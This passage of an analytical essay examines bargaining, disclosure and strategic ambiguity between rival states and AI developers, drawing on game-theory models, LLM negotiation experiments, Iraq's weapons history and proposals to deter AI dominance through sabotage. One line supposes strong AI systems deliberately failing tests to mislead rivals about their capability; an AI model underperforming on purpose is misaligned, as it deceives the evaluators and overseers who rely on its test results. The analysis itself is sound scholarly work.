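A weak B loses more than 0.2 under every rule. B's average share falls only when A makes the final offer, because a strong B then gains nothing to balance the weak B's loss. A developer that doesn't yet know how strong its system will be might therefore agree to future inspections under the other two rules. Once it knows its system is weak, it would want to avoid them under all three.

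### Why exposure discourages investment

A party that expects such losses may also act differently before bargaining begins. Suppose a supplier can spend $8,000 adapting a machine for one customer, which raises its value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the machine. Once the supplier has spent the money, the customer can offer $1,000, and the supplier will accept because it would otherwise get nothing. A supplier that foresees this doesn't adapt the machine, and the two sides miss a net gain of $4,000. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

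In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play this game. When the buyer set the price afterwards, no seller adapted the machine. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, the seller invested in 41.5 per cent of pairs. Even when the researchers told buyer models that the seller had already adapted the machine, the models offered at most $1,000.

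A contract helped only if it prevented the buyer from making its own offer. Every seller adapted when the buyer had to buy at $15,000 or not at all. No seller adapted when the buyer could ignore that price and make its own offer, compared with 67.2 per cent of pairs in the human experiment. The experimenters in the human study thought people treated the agreed price as a benchmark for what they were entitled to. The models showed no sign of this, even without an instruction to maximise profit. However, the prompt stated the payoffs, and each game was played only once, so neither side had a reputation to protect.

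*Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) notes that the severity of hold-up depends on how the two sides bargain and on what each knows about the other's investment. In *Profiling and Endogenous Valuation*, Nguyen and Tan (2026) study a buyer who can invest to make a product more valuable to them before the seller names a price. If the seller can see that the buyer has invested, she charges the full value, so no buyer invests.

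Nguyen and Tan then suppose that the seller can't see the investment but may know something about its cost to the buyer. For example, investing might raise the product's value from $10 to $20 and cost anywhere from $2 to $8, with every amount equally likely. Their formulas then give these averages.

| What the seller knows | Buyer's gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the buyer invested | $0 | $10 |
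| The buyer's exact cost of investing | $0 | $10 |
| Nothing about this buyer | $0.75 | $10 |
| A well-chosen partial signal | $0.99 | $11 |

The partial signal groups buyers who can invest cheaply with buyers who won't invest, so the seller does best by charging the whole group $10. Complete information about costs is worse for both sides than this signal, because it removes the buyer's reason to create the value the seller hopes to capture.

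Rivals can face the same problem. A developer that builds its data centres around another country's chips gains more from good relations with that country and loses more if those relations break down. If the other country can see this dependence, it can demand more. Inspection instead increases the reward for investing in strength. When q = 0.7 and A makes the final offer, a weak B that becomes strong gains 0.3 if A can see the change and nothing if A can't. Openness could therefore discourage B from depending on its rival and encourage it to arm.

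### A rule the opponent can read

A can also exploit B by reading the rule B uses to accept or refuse offers. Suppose A already knows that B is weak, and they would normally bargain to an even split of the savings, which gives B 0.3. B instead sends a program that accepts any share of at least 0.2. By reading the program's code and committing to demand 0.8 and fight if B refuses, A gains the power to make a final offer. The program accepts, and B loses a further 0.1 although A has learned nothing new about B's strength.

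In a second game, Yao, Yang and colleagues tested whether models would exploit such a rule. The models bought from a program that would accept any price of at least $500, a limit they could work out from the rules. Opus and Sol offered exactly $500 in all 384 decisions where they set the price. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, often offered far more. When the researchers spelled out how the program would respond, Haiku stopped overpaying and Luna's average overpayment fell by about half.

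B can protect itself with a tougher rule. If its program refuses anything below 0.4 and A reads it before making any commitment, A does best to offer 0.4, since fighting a weak B is worth only 0.6 to A. In that case, B benefits from having readable code. Readable code is most dangerous for a party whose program accepts anything better than a fight, as a rational party that cannot commit would.

Tougher rules bring back the danger of incompatible commitments. If A commits to demanding 0.8 and B to demanding 0.4 before either has read the other's code, they will fight. Owners take a milder version of this risk when they give an agent a stricter limit than their own. A buyer willing to pay $1,000 who told their agent to stop at $700 would miss any deal between the two prices.

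Designers of negotiating agents often just tell them to keep their limit secret. The prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of such agents, forbids them to reveal it in their messages. An opponent may still be able to infer the limit from the pattern of an agent's concessions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) mentions this kind of leak but does not measure it.

### One side informed, or both

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $1,000 and a seller would accept $400. If the seller learns the buyer's limit and can make a final offer, it will ask for nearly $1,000, whether or not the buyer knows the seller's limit. If both limits are known and the seller can't make a final offer, the two might split the gain evenly and settle on $700. Disclosing both limits therefore protects the buyer only if the buyer can use what it learns, for example by making a counteroffer.

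Current models don't always exploit what they know. In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, sellers got between 43 and 50 per cent of the gain on average, depending on the model, when both agents knew both limits. When only one side knew both limits, the informed side got 28 to 42 per cent. The uninformed side tended to make a demanding offer, and the informed side conceded towards it.

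Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar in negotiations over ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. Telling the seller's agent which terms mattered most to the buyer made the buyer better off and the seller worse off. The seller's agent identified the buyer's priorities correctly but often conceded them without getting enough in return.

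Relying on such generosity would be risky for B, because training a model to seek profit can remove it, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues found with their informed buyer. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* therefore estimates the loss from disclosure against a rational opponent, which it describes as harsher than current models.

Who makes the offer also affects who profits from disclosure. Erdogan and colleagues ran price negotiations limited to one offer and one reply. When the seller made the offer, giving it the buyer's exact limit increased its gain with all ten models tested. When the buyer made the offer, informing only the seller increased the seller's gain with just one of the ten.

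Revealing both limits made the first mover's advantage larger. GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3 per cent of the gain when they made the only offer and 0.4 per cent when they could only reply. With six messages instead of two, the gap narrowed, and these shares were 74.5 and 32.6 per cent. Even with six messages, Grok 4.7 sellers got 98.7 per cent when they went first and 17.4 per cent when they didn't.

### When exact information destroys value

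A revealed limit can affect the total gain as well as how it is divided. Besides price negotiations, Erdogan and colleagues studied a trading game and an auction, two markets in which harder bargaining could reduce the total gain. In the trading game, two agents swapped units of goods that they valued differently. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded only if the bid was at least the asking price.

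The researchers compared three levels of information. At the lowest level, agents knew only their own values or costs. At the middle level, they also learned how the other side ranked the goods or, in the auction, how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. At the highest level, they learned the exact figures. The table shows how much of the greatest possible gain the agents achieved at the upper two levels.

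| Market | Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |

In the auctions, exact figures led agents on both sides to claim too much. A seller with a cost of 40 that sees a buyer's value of 90 might ask for 75, while the buyer, seeing the seller's cost, bids 55. They don't trade, although both would have gained at any price between 40 and 90. With exact information, sellers on all ten models set prices further above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten bid further below their values. The losses were generally largest where the potential gains from each trade were largest.

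These failures can't be due to private information, because the agents knew all the relevant figures. They are closer to failures caused by incompatible commitments. Disclosure removed private information as an obstacle to a deal, but it made the commitment problem worse.

In the trading game, an agent that knows which of two goods the other prefers can usually find a good swap. Knowing the other's exact values mainly helps it judge how much more it can demand before the other refuses. When the agent that moved second had more to gain from demanding more of the first, GPT-6 Sol made 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that increased its own gain while reducing the total gain, up from 0.63. The second agent gained 11.1 percentage points of the greatest possible total, and the first lost 22.5 points.

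Sonnet 5 had been missing good swaps, and the help exact values gave it in finding them outweighed the temptation they created. Good swaps are also harder to find when there are more goods. With ten goods instead of two, exact values improved the results of nine models and barely changed those of GPT-6 Sol.

The pattern was similar when the researchers paired different models, testing every pairing of GPT-5.1, Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. With exact information, all six pairings did worse in auctions, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. In price negotiations, the researchers scored results by whether the agents agreed and how evenly they shared the gain. Exact information raised every pairing's score when the possible gain was small, but lowered the score of every pairing that included GPT-5.1 when the gain was large. If this carries over to conflict, disclosure would help most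 when the sides would lose little by fighting and the bargaining range is narrow.

Erdogan and colleagues told the price negotiators that fairness would earn them nothing, and ran the models with low reasoning effort. They also didn't measure how much a model's choices vary when a case is repeated. The large falls in the auctions are still hard to dismiss, but agents with other instructions might claim less.

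### A task in which openness helped

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In its game, two agents draw on shared supplies, such as wood and stone, to complete private projects. Each can send up to five messages before they choose what to take. If together they take more of any material than is available, neither gets anything. Each pair plays four rounds.

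In 120 games, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could see each other's project details. Across all conditions, their joint reward rose from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent of the best possible. However, they were no more likely to find the best joint plan, and they became twice as likely to repeat a plan that they could have improved. The most favourable condition, in which the agents kept the same partner throughout and had strongly conflicting goals, covered only about 20 games. In those games, their joint reward rose from 78.1 to 89.0 per cent of the best possible, and the share of rounds in which they took too much fell from 11.2 to 3.8 per cent.

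The shared penalty can't fully explain the contrast with the auctions, because agents that claim too much in an auction can also end up with nothing. But agents in the auctions chose only once, all at the same time, with no chance to talk or learn from a failure. Another difference is that knowing a partner needs wood helps an agent plan around that need, whereas knowing a seller's cost mainly helps a buyer decide how little to offer. Revealing what each side needs therefore seems safer than revealing the least each side would accept.

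### Revealing only that a deal exists

A verifier could see both limits and announce only that some price would benefit both sides, as in one condition of Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations. An even split scored 1 and disagreement scored 0. With six messages, Grok 4.7 scored 0.71 with the announcement and 0.17 with exact figures. GPT-5.1 also did better with the announcement, but seven of the ten models did better with exact figures.

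In theory, the announcement may not change a final offer. Suppose a seller has a cost of 60 and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 100. Its best price is 80. Learning that the limit is above 60 doesn't change that price, because the seller could never have sold at a profit to a buyer with a lower limit. At 80, the buyer refuses half the time even when a deal is possible.

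This remedy would be even less useful to A and B in the running example. They already know that a deal exists, because fighting always wastes 0.2. But A doesn't know how much B needs, and any signal that helps A learn this may also expose B if B is weak.

### A mediator that sees both limits

A mediator could use the exact limits to find a deal without passing them on. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in 30 of their trading markets by telling a third copy of the same model to propose a swap that maximised the total gain, which each agent could accept or reject. The mediator came close to the maximum total with all four models tested when it had exact values, but did worse than direct negotiation when it had only rankings. Agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with rankings than with exact values.

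In the running example at q = 0.4, a mediator that has verified B's type could propose giving B 0.5 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A would keep 0.62 on average, compared with 0.60 from its tough offer. A weak B would get 0.3 instead of 0.2, a strong B would do no worse than by fighting, and there would be no war.

However, the proposal reveals B's type. When A sees a proposal of 0.3, it knows that B is weak, so A would rather reject the proposal and offer 0.2. The agents in the experiment couldn't do this, because rejecting the mediator's only proposal ended the game. A mediator between real rivals would need A to agree to the terms before seeing them, which is the same kind of binding promise that conditional disclosure requires.

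## Deliberate ambiguity as a deterrent

If B is weak, hiding how strong it is may help it avoid an attack as well as get better terms. If A can't tell weak targets from strong ones, and attacking a strong one would hurt A badly, A may leave both alone.

### Why an attacker might leave everyone alone

Suppose A can either attack B or do nothing. Attacking a weak B raises A's payoff by 0.3, and attacking a strong B lowers it by 0.5. If B is strong with probability q, an attack changes A's payoff on average by

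0.3(1 − q) − 0.5q = 0.3 − 0.8q,

which is negative whenever q is above 0.375. A then attacks nobody. Weak Bs are safe because of pooling, since they look the same as strong ones.

When q, the share of Bs that are strong, is above this threshold, disclosure exposes weak Bs to attack. At q = 0.5, A attacks no one if B's type is hidden, but attacks the weak half if it knows their types. When q is below the threshold, A attacks every B if it can't tell them apart, so disclosure protects the strong ones. At q = 0.3, for example, A attacks only the weak 70 per cent if it knows their types.

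*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) mentions a similar effect in research on crime. Concealed protective devices also benefit people who have none, so too few people buy them.

This protection lasts only if strong Bs have no reason to prove their strength. At q = 0.5 a strong B is already safe, so it gains nothing by doing so. If the doubt harmed it, through worse terms or minor attacks for example, it would disclose its strength. The resulting unravelling would expose the weak Bs, because only they would stay silent.

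### What B can leave unclear

In the example, B is ambiguous about its capability. B can also be ambiguous about its intentions, such as whether it wants a weapon only for self-defence. This is riskier, because A may attack as a precaution in case B's intentions are bad.

B can also leave its threshold for responding unclear. Suppose A can take up to three steps against B, such as increasingly serious intrusions into its computer networks. Each step gains A 0.1 unless B responds, in which case A loses 0.5 and stops. If B announces that it will respond to the third step, A takes two. If A thinks B is equally likely to respond to the first, second or third, A takes none, because even the first step has a one-in-three chance of provoking a response.

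### Ambiguity instead of a weapon

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small power, B, can try to acquire advanced weapons, and a big power, A, decides whether to attack it. Inspectors can tell without error whether B has the weapons, but not whether B is a "crazy" type that might share them with terrorists. B doesn't know whether A is a dove that doesn't want to attack, a hawk that wants to attack whether or not B is armed, or an opportunist that wants to attack only if B is unarmed.

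An armed B has reason to show its weapons to scare off opportunists, but A might take this as a sign that B is crazy and attack for that reason. Unravelling therefore need not happen. The model has one equilibrium in which A always learns whether B is armed and another in which it never does.

If A learns the truth, a weapon can prevent an attack as well as help B fight one. If A never learns it, the weapon only helps B once an attack has begun, so B has less reason to acquire it. Let k be the cost of trying to acquire the weapon, σ the chance of success, and γ the amount by which the weapon reduces B's loss from an attack. Under ambiguity, B gains by trying only if

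chance of attack > k/(σγ).

For example, suppose B loses 1 if it is attacked while unarmed and 0.5 if it is attacked while armed. Trying to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and works half the time, so B tries only if the chance of attack is at least 0.1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. A is a dove with probability 0.4, a hawk with probability 0.1 and an opportunist with probability 0.5. If the opportunists' gains from attacking are evenly spread and crazy types are very rare, the model gives the following results.

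| | A always learns the truth | A never learns the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B tries to arm | 100% | 80% |
| Chance that B is armed | 50% | 40% |
| Chance that A attacks | 35% | 40% |
| B's average payoff | −0.425 | −0.400 |

Ambiguity reduces the spread of weapons here, but some opportunists attack an armed B that they would have left alone if they had known it was armed. B is still slightly better off. Every type of A is also better off if living in peace with an armed B does A more than two thirds of the harm that B's weapons would do to it in a war.

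This contradicts the usual argument that inspections promote peace. A can't credibly promise not to attack B if inspectors find B unarmed, but forgoing inspections has much the same effect as such a promise would. Ambiguity benefits every type of A only when weapons are moderately expensive, however. If they are expensive enough, B won't try to acquire them even if A inspects. If they are cheap, B will probably try either way, and opportunistic types of A would rather know whether it succeeded.

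In Baliga and Sjöström's model, A can also say whether it wants inspections. Some opportunists demand them, while doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message because they want B to stay unarmed. If hawks are too common compared with doves, the message no longer reassures B.

One objection is that governments, unlike B in the example, don't decide at random whether to build weapons. Baliga and Sjöström reply that B's choice could depend on how much its programme would cost. If only B knows the cost, A is as unsure whether B is armed as it would be if B chose at random.

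### Israel's undeclared weapons

Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons but has a policy of ambiguity about them. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a blog post about a seminar on the model, describes this policy as particularly puzzling, since a strong state should normally want its rivals to know it is strong.

Baliga and Sjöström quote one explanation for Israel's nuclear ambiguity, which is that it gives Israel a deterrent without an open declaration that could bring sanctions or encourage an arms race. A North Korean official similarly told visiting American scientists that confirming his country had nuclear weapons might cause the United States to act against it.

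Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons is weak evidence that doubt deters attacks. If rivals are almost certain that the weapons exist, that belief deters them, and official silence mainly avoids the reaction that an announcement would provoke.

### Iraq before 2003

Iraq was in nearly the opposite position, since many governments believed it had weapons it no longer possessed. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the Duelfer report on Iraq's weapons programmes, the Iraq Survey Group (2004) concluded that little of Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons capability had survived 1991. Saddam Hussein's main goal was to end United Nations sanctions, but he also wanted to be able to rebuild these weapons later, mainly because of Iran.

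Iraq had to convince the UN that it had disarmed while leaving Iran in doubt, and these goals conflicted. Saddam worried that inspections would expose Iraq's weakness, and compared this to a blow to a warrior's wrist that disables the whole arm. RFE/RL's report on Duelfer's testimony to the US Senate describes a strategy of deliberate ambiguity aimed mainly at deterring Iran. Until late 2002, even many senior Iraqi officers weren't sure whether the weapons existed.

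*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with one adversary that might attack if the country is weak and another that might attack if it is growing strong. Whether ambiguity can work depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

Suppose Iran has the same payoffs as A in the first example, so it leaves Iraq alone if it thinks the chance of hidden weapons is above 0.375. The United States would gain 0.2 by attacking an Iraq with weapons and lose 0.3 by attacking one without them, so it attacks only if it thinks the chance is above 0.6. If both countries put the chance between 0.375 and 0.6, neither attacks. But suppose fear of terrorism raises the American gain from attacking an armed Iraq from 0.2 to 0.6. The United States then attacks if it thinks the chance is above one third, so no shared estimate can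 keep both countries away.

### Was Saddam bluffing?

Scholars disagree about whether Saddam deliberately maintained doubt about his weapons. Baliga and Sjöström cite research on captured Iraqi records, according to which he refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, also uses Iraqi records but finds "no new evidence" that Saddam was bluffing to deter regional rivals or domestic uprisings.

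In Pauly's account, Iraqi officials feared that new admissions would bring more punishment, so they tried to admit only what they thought their opponents already knew. In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes a similar problem, in which both new revelations and continued denial made it less likely that sanctions would end, and Saddam's difficulty in controlling his own officials made this harder to solve. Coe and Vaynman's explanation, that Iraq's enemies could use what inspectors learned against it, does not require a bluff either.

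The Duelfer report relied heavily on interviews with detained officials, many of whom feared prosecution. Recordings made at the time are probably better evidence of what Saddam thought, though he may not have told his advisers about a bluff. He could also have both feared punishment for admitting anything and welcomed Iran's uncertainty.

If Pauly is right, some of the ambiguity was accidental. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons along with evidence of its past programmes, so it had less evidence to offer when it later wanted to convince others that the weapons were gone. By the time it readmitted inspectors in 2002, it had no programme left to give up.

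It is also unclear how much the doubt contributed to the American invasion. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro argue that the main American motive was to prevent Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. A reply on the blog objects that there was little uncertainty, because the Bush administration was convinced Iraq was developing such weapons, and asks why Saddam didn't give in. Another post there suggests that Saddam may have thought deterring Iran was worth occasional American air strikes, at least until the United States made its intentions clear in February 2003.

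*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides scholars into those who think the United States invaded mainly for security and those who think it invaded to preserve and extend its dominance. If the second group is right, even perfect proof that Iraq had disarmed might not have prevented the war.

### An AI that can't credibly stay silent

An informed AI can make ambiguity impossible even if it wants to help the party it exposes. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) prove this with an example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table shows what each side gets.

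| Attacker's choice | Payoff to a strong defender | Payoff to a weak defender | Attacker's payoff if the defender is strong | Attacker's payoff if the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If the attacker doesn't know the defender's type, its average payoff is 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from not attacking. It therefore chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

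Now suppose an AI knows the defender's type, can prove it publicly, and wants the defender to do as well as possible. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it, because the attacker then does nothing and the defender gets 3 instead of 2. If the AI stays silent, the attacker can therefore infer that the defender is weak, and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3.5.

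The AI could prevent this by committing in advance to say nothing. Without such a commitment, it would always want to speak when the defender was strong. A defender that knew its own strength and could prove it would face the same problem.

The result depends on how likely the defender is to be strong. If this chance were below one quarter, the attacker would launch a major attack without any information, so disclosure would help strong defenders without further harming weak ones. If it were above two thirds, the attacker would leave everyone alone, and the AI would have no need to disclose anything. The AI's disclosure does harm between these levels, where doubt prevents a major attack but still causes a strong defender some loss.

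Mattsson and colleagues prove only that such games exist, not that they are common. The large fall in the defender's payoff also depends on their choice of −10 for a major attack on a weak defender. Still, the example shows that it can be dangerous to give a system both the ability to prove a party's strength and the freedom to choose when.

### Could AI systems keep rivals guessing?

A rival can remove the protection an AI system gets from ambiguity with a test that isn't very accurate. Suppose q is 0.5 in the first example, and A's test identifies strong and weak Bs equally well. If the test is right more than 62.5 per cent of the time, a B that appears weak has less than a 0.375 chance of being strong, so A attacks it. At q = 0.8, the test would have to be right more than about 87 per cent of the time.

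Developers can still leave rivals unsure about their unreleased systems, or about how many copies they could run in a conflict. A poor test score is also less reliable evidence of weakness if a rival knows that some strong systems fail tests on purpose.

An AI system's threshold for responding may be harder to hide, because a rival with a copy of the system could search for the threshold in simulated crises without risking a real response. This would work only if the copy behaved as the real system does.

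B could restore some uncertainty by making its system respond at random. Suppose the system can hurt A and retaliates against an attack with probability 0.4. An attack then changes A's payoff by 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.02 on average, so A does not attack even if it has read all of the system's code. Always retaliating would deter A more strongly, but retaliating at random would start fewer wars if the system mistook an accident for an attack.

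B would have to draw the random number from a source A couldn't predict or copy, and be bound to the result. Randomizing its responses also wouldn't increase B's capability. To create doubt about that capability, B would have to vary something A couldn't observe, such as whether it had built a second system.

### Worst-case planning and probing

A rival may respond to ambiguity by preparing for the worst, which can make the ambiguity much less effective as a deterrent. Suppose A prepares as if B were strong and adopts a defence that reduces its loss from attacking a strong B from 0.5 to 0.1. An attack now gains A 0.3 − 0.4q on average, so A will attack whenever q is below 0.75, compared with 0.375 before.

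Iraq's leaders, for example, assumed that Iran was trying to build nuclear weapons, even though their own intelligence service did not contradict Iran's claim that its reactors were for peaceful purposes.

Ambiguity also gives a rival a reason to test the limits. Suppose A can take ten steps against B instead of three, with the same payoffs, and B's threshold for responding is equally likely to be at any of them. The first step is now worth the risk, because it has only a one-in-ten chance of provoking a response. A gains on average by trying the first four, which together have a 40 per cent chance of provoking one. If B had announced its threshold, A could have stopped just short of it and avoided a fight.

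A can also probe B's strength. Suppose q = 0.5 and a strong B responds to a minor intrusion 30 per cent of the time, while a weak B never can. After one unanswered intrusion, A puts the chance that B is strong at 0.41, and after two, at 0.33, which is low enough for A to attack. A strong B could prevent this by responding every time, but A would then know that any B that didn't respond was weak.

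## Hidden investment in capability and preventive attack

In most of the examples so far, B's strength was fixed and A only had to guess what it was. B may also be able to become stronger in secret. A then has to account for what B is building as well as what B already has, and may consider a preventive attack, attacking now because it expects B to be stronger later. This kind of uncertainty is harder to deal with because B decides whether to build partly by guessing what A will see.

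### A secret build-up

Suppose B can spend 0.24 on a secret project. If it succeeds, B gains 0.3 and A loses 0.3, because a stronger B can demand better terms. A can attack before B finishes, which always stops the project. A loses 0.1 by attacking, and the attack also damages B. Neither amount depends on whether there was a project to stop.

If A could see the project, it would attack, since losing 0.1 is better than losing 0.3. B would then have wasted 0.24, so it doesn't start. A sees that B isn't building anything and leaves it alone.

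If A sees nothing, neither side can afford to be predictable. If A never attacked, B would build and make a profit of 0.06. If B always built, A would always attack, and B would do better to stop building. But if B never built, A would never attack, and B could safely start again. In equilibrium, B builds with probability x and A attacks with probability y, such that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour:

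0.3x = 0.1, so x = 1/3

0.3(1 − y) = 0.24, so y = 0.2.

A attacks without knowing what B has done, so two thirds of its attacks come when B has built nothing. A loses 0.1 on average, whereas it would lose nothing if it could see what B had done. B is worse off too, because it only breaks even on the project and sometimes suffers an attack.

If A lost less in carrying out an attack, B would be more cautious, but A wouldn't attack less often. If A lost only 0.03, B would build 10 per cent of the time. A would still attack 20 per cent of the time, and nine out of ten attacks would be mistakes.

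A could pay B not to build. A payment of 0.08 would be worth more to B than the project and would cost A less than its average loss of 0.1. But if A can't see whether B builds, B can take the payment and build anyway.

If B has built nothing, it would like to prove that to A. This is hard because A would have to search everywhere B might be building to be sure there was no project.

### How much A has to see

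In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study secret build-ups with a bargaining model. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state chooses and a rival can deter. Earlier writers had thought that such a shift, when caused by economic growth, was enough to cause a preventive war. In the model, peace prevails if the rival can see the investment perfectly, because a small shift isn't worth a war and the threat of attack deters a large one.

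In the example, war is possible when three conditions hold:

- The project is worth more to B than it costs (0.3 is more than 0.24).
- The project would harm A more than an attack would (0.3 is more than 0.1).
- A's chance of detecting the project in time, d, is too low to deter B, which means that 0.3(1 − d) is more than 0.24.

The last condition holds only when d is below 0.2. So if A detects only slightly more than a fifth of projects but never raises a false alarm, B doesn't build and A doesn't attack.

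False alarms make peace harder to maintain. If B never built, A would know every alarm was false and ignore it, so B could build safely. B must therefore build some of the time, and A must act on some of the alarms.

| What A can detect | Chance that B builds | Chance that A attacks | Share of attacks that hit a B that built nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 20% | 67% |
| 10% of projects, with no false alarms | 36% | 14% | 50% |
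| 60% of projects, with a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no project | 8% | 5% | 67% |
| More than 20% of projects, with no false alarms | 0% | 0% | None |

A also needs better detection when B has more to gain. If the project were worth ten times what it cost, A would have to detect at least 90 per cent of such projects to deter B.

Debs and Monteiro use their model to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, whose causes scholars dispute. Most models assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead models states that have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. It suggests that commitment problems still cause some wars, but may cause fewer than the standard models predict.

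### Arming to keep a rival guessing

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, argue that states create the private information that much of bargaining theory takes as given. In their model, two states begin with no private information and invest in arms before they bargain. Each has reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it has invested, even though this creates a risk of war.

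The running example shows why. Suppose B starts out weak and can secretly become strong at a cost of 0.1. A then makes a final offer of 0.2 or 0.5. If A were sure that B had armed, it would offer 0.5, but B could then have had the same offer without arming. If A were sure that B was weak, it would offer 0.2, and B would have done better to arm and fight for 0.5. In equilibrium, B arms 60 per cent of the time, A makes the low offer a third of the time, and they fight 20 per cent of the time.

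If A could see whether B had armed, A and B would never fight, but B would arm every time. The extra spending on arms would exactly offset the savings from not fighting, so neither would be better off on average.

Meirowitz and Morelli examine what outsiders can do about secret arming and find that raising the cost of arms makes destructive wars more likely. The same happens here if arming costs B 0.2 instead of 0.1. A makes the low offer twice as often, and the chance of a fight rises to 40 per cent. B stops arming entirely only if the cost is above 0.3.

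In the earlier example of preventive attack, a higher cost has the opposite effect. Raising the cost of the project from 0.24 to 0.27 halves the chance of an attack, because less frequent attacks are enough to discourage B. Limits on AI chip exports might therefore make conflict less likely if a country would attack a rival that might be building in secret, and more likely if it would respond with tougher demands.

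### Waiting until a weapon seems close

A real project takes years, so A also has to decide when to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that tries to build nuclear weapons while a rival watches its progress imperfectly. If the two states have no deal to stop the programme, the rival waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent.

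Suppose an attack costs A 0.1 and a finished weapon would cost it 0.3, as before. Each year, B finishes the weapon with probability m and abandons the project with probability 0.2. If A waits a year and then attacks a project that is still running, it can expect to lose

0.3m + 0.1(0.8 − m) = 0.08 + 0.2m.

This is less than 0.1 when m is below 0.1, so A should wait while the weapon still seems far off and attack at once if m is above 0.1. If A underestimates m, B may surprise it with a finished weapon, and if A overestimates m, it may attack a project that B was about to give up. Both mistakes happen in Bas and Coe's model, along with crises over how far a programme has got.

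The danger of a preventive attack passes once B has the weapon. Bas and Coe prove that A then offers B enough to keep the peace, and B accepts. A state that expects this has reason to shorten the period in which an attack could still stop it from getting the weapon.

According to the introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have attacked nuclear programmes more than ten times, and many of the programmes they hit were officially peaceful and under international safeguards. Accepting inspectors therefore doesn't guarantee safety from attack. The attackers were not necessarily mistaken, because a civilian programme can bring a country closer to a bomb.

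According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe warn that improved intelligence, sabotage and the ability to strike can all backfire, because a policy that discourages one country from seeking weapons may encourage another.

### What outsiders can see of an AI project

An AI project leaves some visible signs. Large data centres need land, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity, and in September 2026 Epoch AI ranked the largest by power capacity. A rival government with its own satellites could presumably do at least as well.

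Outsiders can't see how well a developer uses its chips. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that better algorithms were making AI development about 6 times more efficient each year, with a range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Suppose two countries have identical data centres, and efficiency improves threefold a year in one and tenfold in the other. After two years, the second country can do as much with its chips as the first could with about eleven times as many.

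Most of that wide range reflects uncertainty about the field that everyone shares, rather than private information. But a developer knows experimental results that its rivals don't, and it may have stronger models than the ones it has released. Including such models raised METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress above the company's own estimate.

The visible signs are also ambiguous. A company can use the same data centre to serve customers, train an ordinary model or seek military superiority. A rival that treated every large data centre as a threat would have many false alarms, but waiting for clearer evidence might leave it too late to act, because a developer can put existing chips to a new use much faster than it can build a data centre.

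### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other from trying to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyber attacks on a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe states would have reason to do this anyway, and that a clear threat could stop the bid from starting.

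Rivals would have reason to act both because the project might succeed and leave them at its owner's mercy and because the owner might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. In a November 2026 essay, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, returned to the danger of losing control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that people could control a system 1,000 times smarter than they are.

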